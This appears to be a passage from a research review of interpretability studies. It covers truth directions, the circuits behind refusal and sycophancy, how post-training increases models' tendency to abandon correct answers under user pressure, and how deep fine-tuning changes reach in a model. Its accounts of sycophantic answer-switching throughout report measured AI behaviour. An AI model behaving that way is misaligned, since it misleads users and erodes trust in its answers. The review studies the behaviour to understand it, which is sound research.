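These tests used short, plain statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or where an inventor lived. Researchers disagree about whether the same direction covers other kinds of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose that models have truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work across many domains to those that work in only one.

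Probes trained in one domain often transferred poorly to another, but a probe trained on all domains together worked well. Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer ($R^2 = 0.98$) from the cosine similarity between probe directions, adjusted for how the model's vectors are spread. The domain-specific directions steered the model better than the general ones.

They found that post-training pushed sycophantic lying further from the other kinds of truth and falsehood. A direction learned from plain statements, such as sentences about cities, could therefore survive post-training intact and still do worse at detecting a false answer that the model gives to please a user. This is compatible with Pandey's finding that sycophancy and lying share attention heads, because the same heads can write different signals into the residual stream.

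Truthfulness doesn't have a single depth either. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. A simple instruction to judge correctness also changed the geometry of the directions and how well the probes generalised. The layer 12 result in Llama therefore applies to one kind of truth judgement under one kind of prompt, and a harder task might well have given a later layer.

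### Refusal and sycophancy in one model

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, traced refusal and sycophancy through the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each behaviour, they took a direction known to control it and looked for the earlier connections between components that produce the direction and the later connections that carry its effect to the output. They counted a set of connections as sufficient if it recovered at least 85 per cent of the difference between a normal run and a disrupted one.

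The researchers instructed the model to be sycophantic or not, and another model scored its replies. Sycophancy in this sense is different from giving up a correct answer. The researchers took one sycophancy direction from the end of the prompt and another from an average over the reply.

| | Refusal | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of the direction | 15 | 15 (prompt), 20 (reply) |
| Connections that rebuild it | 699 (0.27%) | 16,451 (6.3%) for the prompt; 14,656 were too few for the reply |
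| Connections that carry a steering effect | 8,000 (4.1%) | 2,998 (4.3%) for the reply |
| Effect attributed to the single direction | 94% | 30% for the reply |

The directions measured on the prompt come from the same layer for both behaviours. The sycophancy direction comes from a later layer only when the researchers average over the reply, so the apparent gap in depth depends on which tokens they use, even within one model.

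Refusal and sycophancy differ more clearly in how far each is concentrated in a single direction. A small set of connections rebuilds the refusal direction. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu disabled the 3,000 most important ones, then restored only the vector's component along the refusal direction, which is a single number at each prompt token. This recovered 94 per cent of the lost refusal score. For sycophancy, they replaced the component along the reply direction with its value under the opposite instruction. This removed only 30 per cent of the model's shift towards sycophantic answers, while replacing the rest of the vector removed 49 per cent.

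The 94 and 30 per cent figures are not directly comparable, however. In the refusal test, the researchers disrupted the model by removing the refusal direction, then chose the connections that best rebuilt that direction. Disabling those connections should mostly cause damage along the same direction, so restoring it should repair most of the damage. The sycophancy test compared two natural instructions, which can change a vector in many ways. For a fair comparison, the refusal test would also need to swap vectors between matched harmful and harmless requests. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu themselves caution against comparing edge counts across unmatched targets.

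An informal experiment posted on a forum suggests a larger difference in depth. It tested sparse autoencoder features in layers 7 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The features that drive refusal had their strongest effect at layer 11, and those that drive sycophancy at layer 18. The sycophancy prompts claimed that three other AIs agreed on a wrong option.

The refusal peak matches the layer that Du and colleagues chose. But layer 18 is just after the point where Chen and colleagues found that the letter of any answer reaches the last position, even when nobody has stated an opinion. Sycophancy may appear later than refusal because a multiple-choice letter arrives later than the signal to begin with "I cannot". The experiment also found no features shared by the two behaviours, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because no refusal feature passed the threshold in the later layers it reported,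 leaving none for the sycophancy features to overlap with.

### What post-training does to sycophancy

If refusal comes mostly from post-training, comparing it with sycophancy also requires knowing when sycophancy arises. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, from base models through fine-tuning to release. It separately measured how firmly a model holds its answer and how far a claim moves it towards another answer (the push).

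Base models already responded to a claim placed before the question, and they gave more weight to some sources than others. The test compared ten pairs of claims, such as a professor's statement and an unreliable stranger's, across five pairs of base and released models and four datasets. The base and released models ranked the two claims in the same order in 196 of the 200 cases.

The base models' deference was modest, though. Mentioning B without endorsing it, as in "One of the listed options is B", gave B between half and all of the boost that a professor's statement did. Much of a claim's effect may therefore come from just mentioning the letter.

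The results were different when the user responded to the model's answer in conversation. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three base models that could be tested this way mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model changed its answers more often than its base did at the same level of certainty. When the user instead replied, "I think the answer is B," post-trained models changed their answers on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same sentence came before the question. Most of them changed answers they were certain of nearly as often as answers they were unsure of.

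Preference training affected the Tülu-3 and OLMo-2 models differently. The Tülu-3 models gave in to doubt expressed without a reason most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced this. In the OLMo-2 models, giving in became more common at every training stage.

This study measured only the models' outputs, so it can't show which layers changed. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined activations in the base and instruct versions of five model families. It used seven misleading cues, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant fact, wrongly labelled examples and a fake earlier answer from the model. At each layer, it computed a difference-in-means direction between questions where the model gave in to the cue and those where it resisted.

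In the instruct models, this direction best predicted the outcome at a relative depth of 0.55 to 0.74. In Llama, the peak was at layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found that answer letters arrive. Gupta and colleagues balanced the letters in each group to check that the direction does not simply encode a particular letter. But the two groups still differ in whether the model is about to follow the cue, so the peak is probably where that decision becomes easy to read. Subtracting the direction from the vectors restored only 7 to 20 per cent of the lost answers, compared with less than 5 per cent for a random direction.

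Most instruct models behaved very differently from their base models. The table uses the published counts and includes only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue and then, with the cue, either kept its answer or switched to the suggested one.

| Family | Base model gave in | Instruct model gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 50% |
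| OLMo-2-7B | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 24% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the push that the other study found in base models, and the prompts may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues gave base and instruct models the same prompts, and the Llama base model produced about 3,200 usable cases, compared with 12,700 for the instruct version. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages*, by contrast, base models were nearly as accurate on most datasets as the models trained from them. A base model that answered A to everything would be right on about a quarter of four-option questions and would never give in. If the chat-style prompts pushed base models towards answering in a similar way, the low rates would be weak evidence about deference.

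Gupta and colleagues also looked for the bias inside the base models, which had too few cases of giving in to compute a direction. They instead labelled each question by whether the instruct model gave in or resisted, and tested whether the base model's vectors separated the two groups. They then subtracted the score from the same test without the cue. In the four families other than Qwen, the cue raised the separation score by only 0.01 to 0.09, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The instruct models' own directions scored 0.20 to 0.31 above guessing.

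That test measures how well the base model's vectors predict whether the instruct model will later give in, so it can't show whether the base model registers the user's opinion. The opinion is in the prompt both when the instruct model gives in and when it resists, so a base model could encode it perfectly and the probe would still find no difference. Weak results would be expected even if the base model already carries the opinion to the last position, as the heads that Chen and colleagues found in the Llama base model suggest it does.

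The researchers also tested the intermediate training stages of one lineage, OLMo-2. The main change came with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, before any training on preferences. After that stage, the rate of giving in had risen from 5.3 to 57.7 per cent, and the direction was already similar to the final one, with a cosine similarity of 0.83.

Post-training may increase sycophancy by giving existing signals more influence on the answer. Chen and colleagues found that largely the same early heads in Llama matter when a user states an opinion with the question and when the user corrects the model's first answer. Base models respond to a stated opinion but often keep their answer when corrected. Sycophancy, like refusal, could therefore be partly a product of post-training even if the heads behind it existed before.

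### Late changes and gradient flow

Several studies have found that post-training changes the later layers most, which could mean that what it teaches belongs there. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) tested whether the pattern depends on what the model is learning. It covers 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compares each model's internal vectors before and after training at seven depths.

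In 189 of 190 runs with standard training methods, the vectors changed more in layers closer to the output. This held for predicting the next word, filling in masked text and learning to tell sentences apart. Because the pattern is so common, it is not by itself evidence of anything special about refusal.

One possible cause is that later layers are closer to the loss and receive larger updates. To remove this difference, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every training step so that its size was the same fraction of the layer's weights:

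$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert}{\lVert W_\ell \rVert} = 0.001$$

Each update kept its direction. If larger late updates caused the whole pattern, the slope of change against depth should be zero. The table shows the slopes for models trained to predict the next token. In sequential blocks, as in Llama, the MLP takes the attention part's output as input, while in parallel blocks both parts take the same input.

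| Model | Block design | Slope, standard training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | Sequential | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.27 |

(For the two larger models, the standard slopes are the ranges that Billa gives for the whole OPT and Pythia families.)

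In Pythia-160M, update size explains the entire slope, but in the larger Pythia the slope is steeper when the updates are equal in size. When Billa trained the smaller text-generating models to tell sentences apart, the slope disappeared or reversed in six of eight cases. Gradient flow explains the late changes in some models and for some training goals, and block design alone doesn't predict which.

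A change to the weights of layer 3 alters the vectors at every later layer, so differences can accumulate towards the output even if every layer has learned the same amount. Equal steps do not remove this effect, so even the slopes that remain do not show that the model learned the task in its late layers.

Billa did not test instruction tuning or safety training, and applied the equal-step control only to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Still, the results are a reason to give less weight to late peaks like those Nguyen and colleagues found after some kinds of safety training, since almost any fine-tuning would produce something close to them. Evidence for earlier layers, such as the protection Li, Yao and colleagues got from freezing layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is harder to dismiss as a by-product of fine-tuning. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same base model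 on an equal number of harmless instructions and subtract the resulting model's profile from that of the safety-trained model.

### A direct test of refusal and recall

None of these studies measures refusal and fact recall in a way that can test whether one is shallower than the other. Du and colleagues come closest, but they had models judge statements rather than recall answers, and they used different criteria to choose the layers for truthfulness and refusal.

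A direct test would use one post-trained model, one chat template and one position, the last token before the reply. For refusal, it would pair harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same wording, like the matched prompts that Son and colleagues wrote. For recall, it would pair questions such as "What is Angela Merkel's mother tongue?" with the same question about someone who grew up speaking French. Both sets would include only pairs where the first token of the reply shows the outcome.

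They would then patch the whole vector from one prompt of each pair into the other, layer by layer. With $E_\ell$ as the normalised effect at layer $\ell$ and $E_0 = 0$, the average depth at which the deciding information arrives is

$$D = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\ell}{L}\,(E_\ell - E_{\ell-1})$$

If half of the effect arrives at layer 10 of 32 and half at layer 20, $D$ is 0.47. $D$ uses the whole curve, so it doesn't depend on a threshold.

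Two further conditions would separate the behaviours from the words that express them. In one, the system prompt would tell the model to decline any request that mentions a river, so that it writes "I cannot" without judging harm. In the other, the prompt would state the person's mother tongue, so that the model can copy the answer without recalling it. The quantity of interest is then

$$(D_{\text{refusal}} - D_{\text{river rule}}) - (D_{\text{recall}} - D_{\text{copying}})$$

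A negative value would mean that refusal depends on earlier layers than recall does, after allowing for the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, -0.1 would correspond to about three layers. A positive value would support the view that refusal is a late addition.

This would show where the model uses the information, but not where training stores it. To find that out, the researchers would have to separate the type of content from when it was learned, because models normally learn facts before refusals. They could fine-tune copies of one base model, some on facts about invented people and others on refusals of an arbitrary new category of request, with the same number of examples and equal steps at every layer. Copying a few fine-tuned layers at a time into the base model would then show which layers carry each change. If facts learned this late were stored in the same layers as the new refusals, any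 difference between ordinary facts and ordinary refusals would probably reflect when the model learned them.

The first half of the test needs only open models and carefully matched prompts, with no training. It should cover several model families, since Choe and colleagues found that recall differs between them. Adding a user's wrong opinion to the same questions could measure sycophancy on the same scale.
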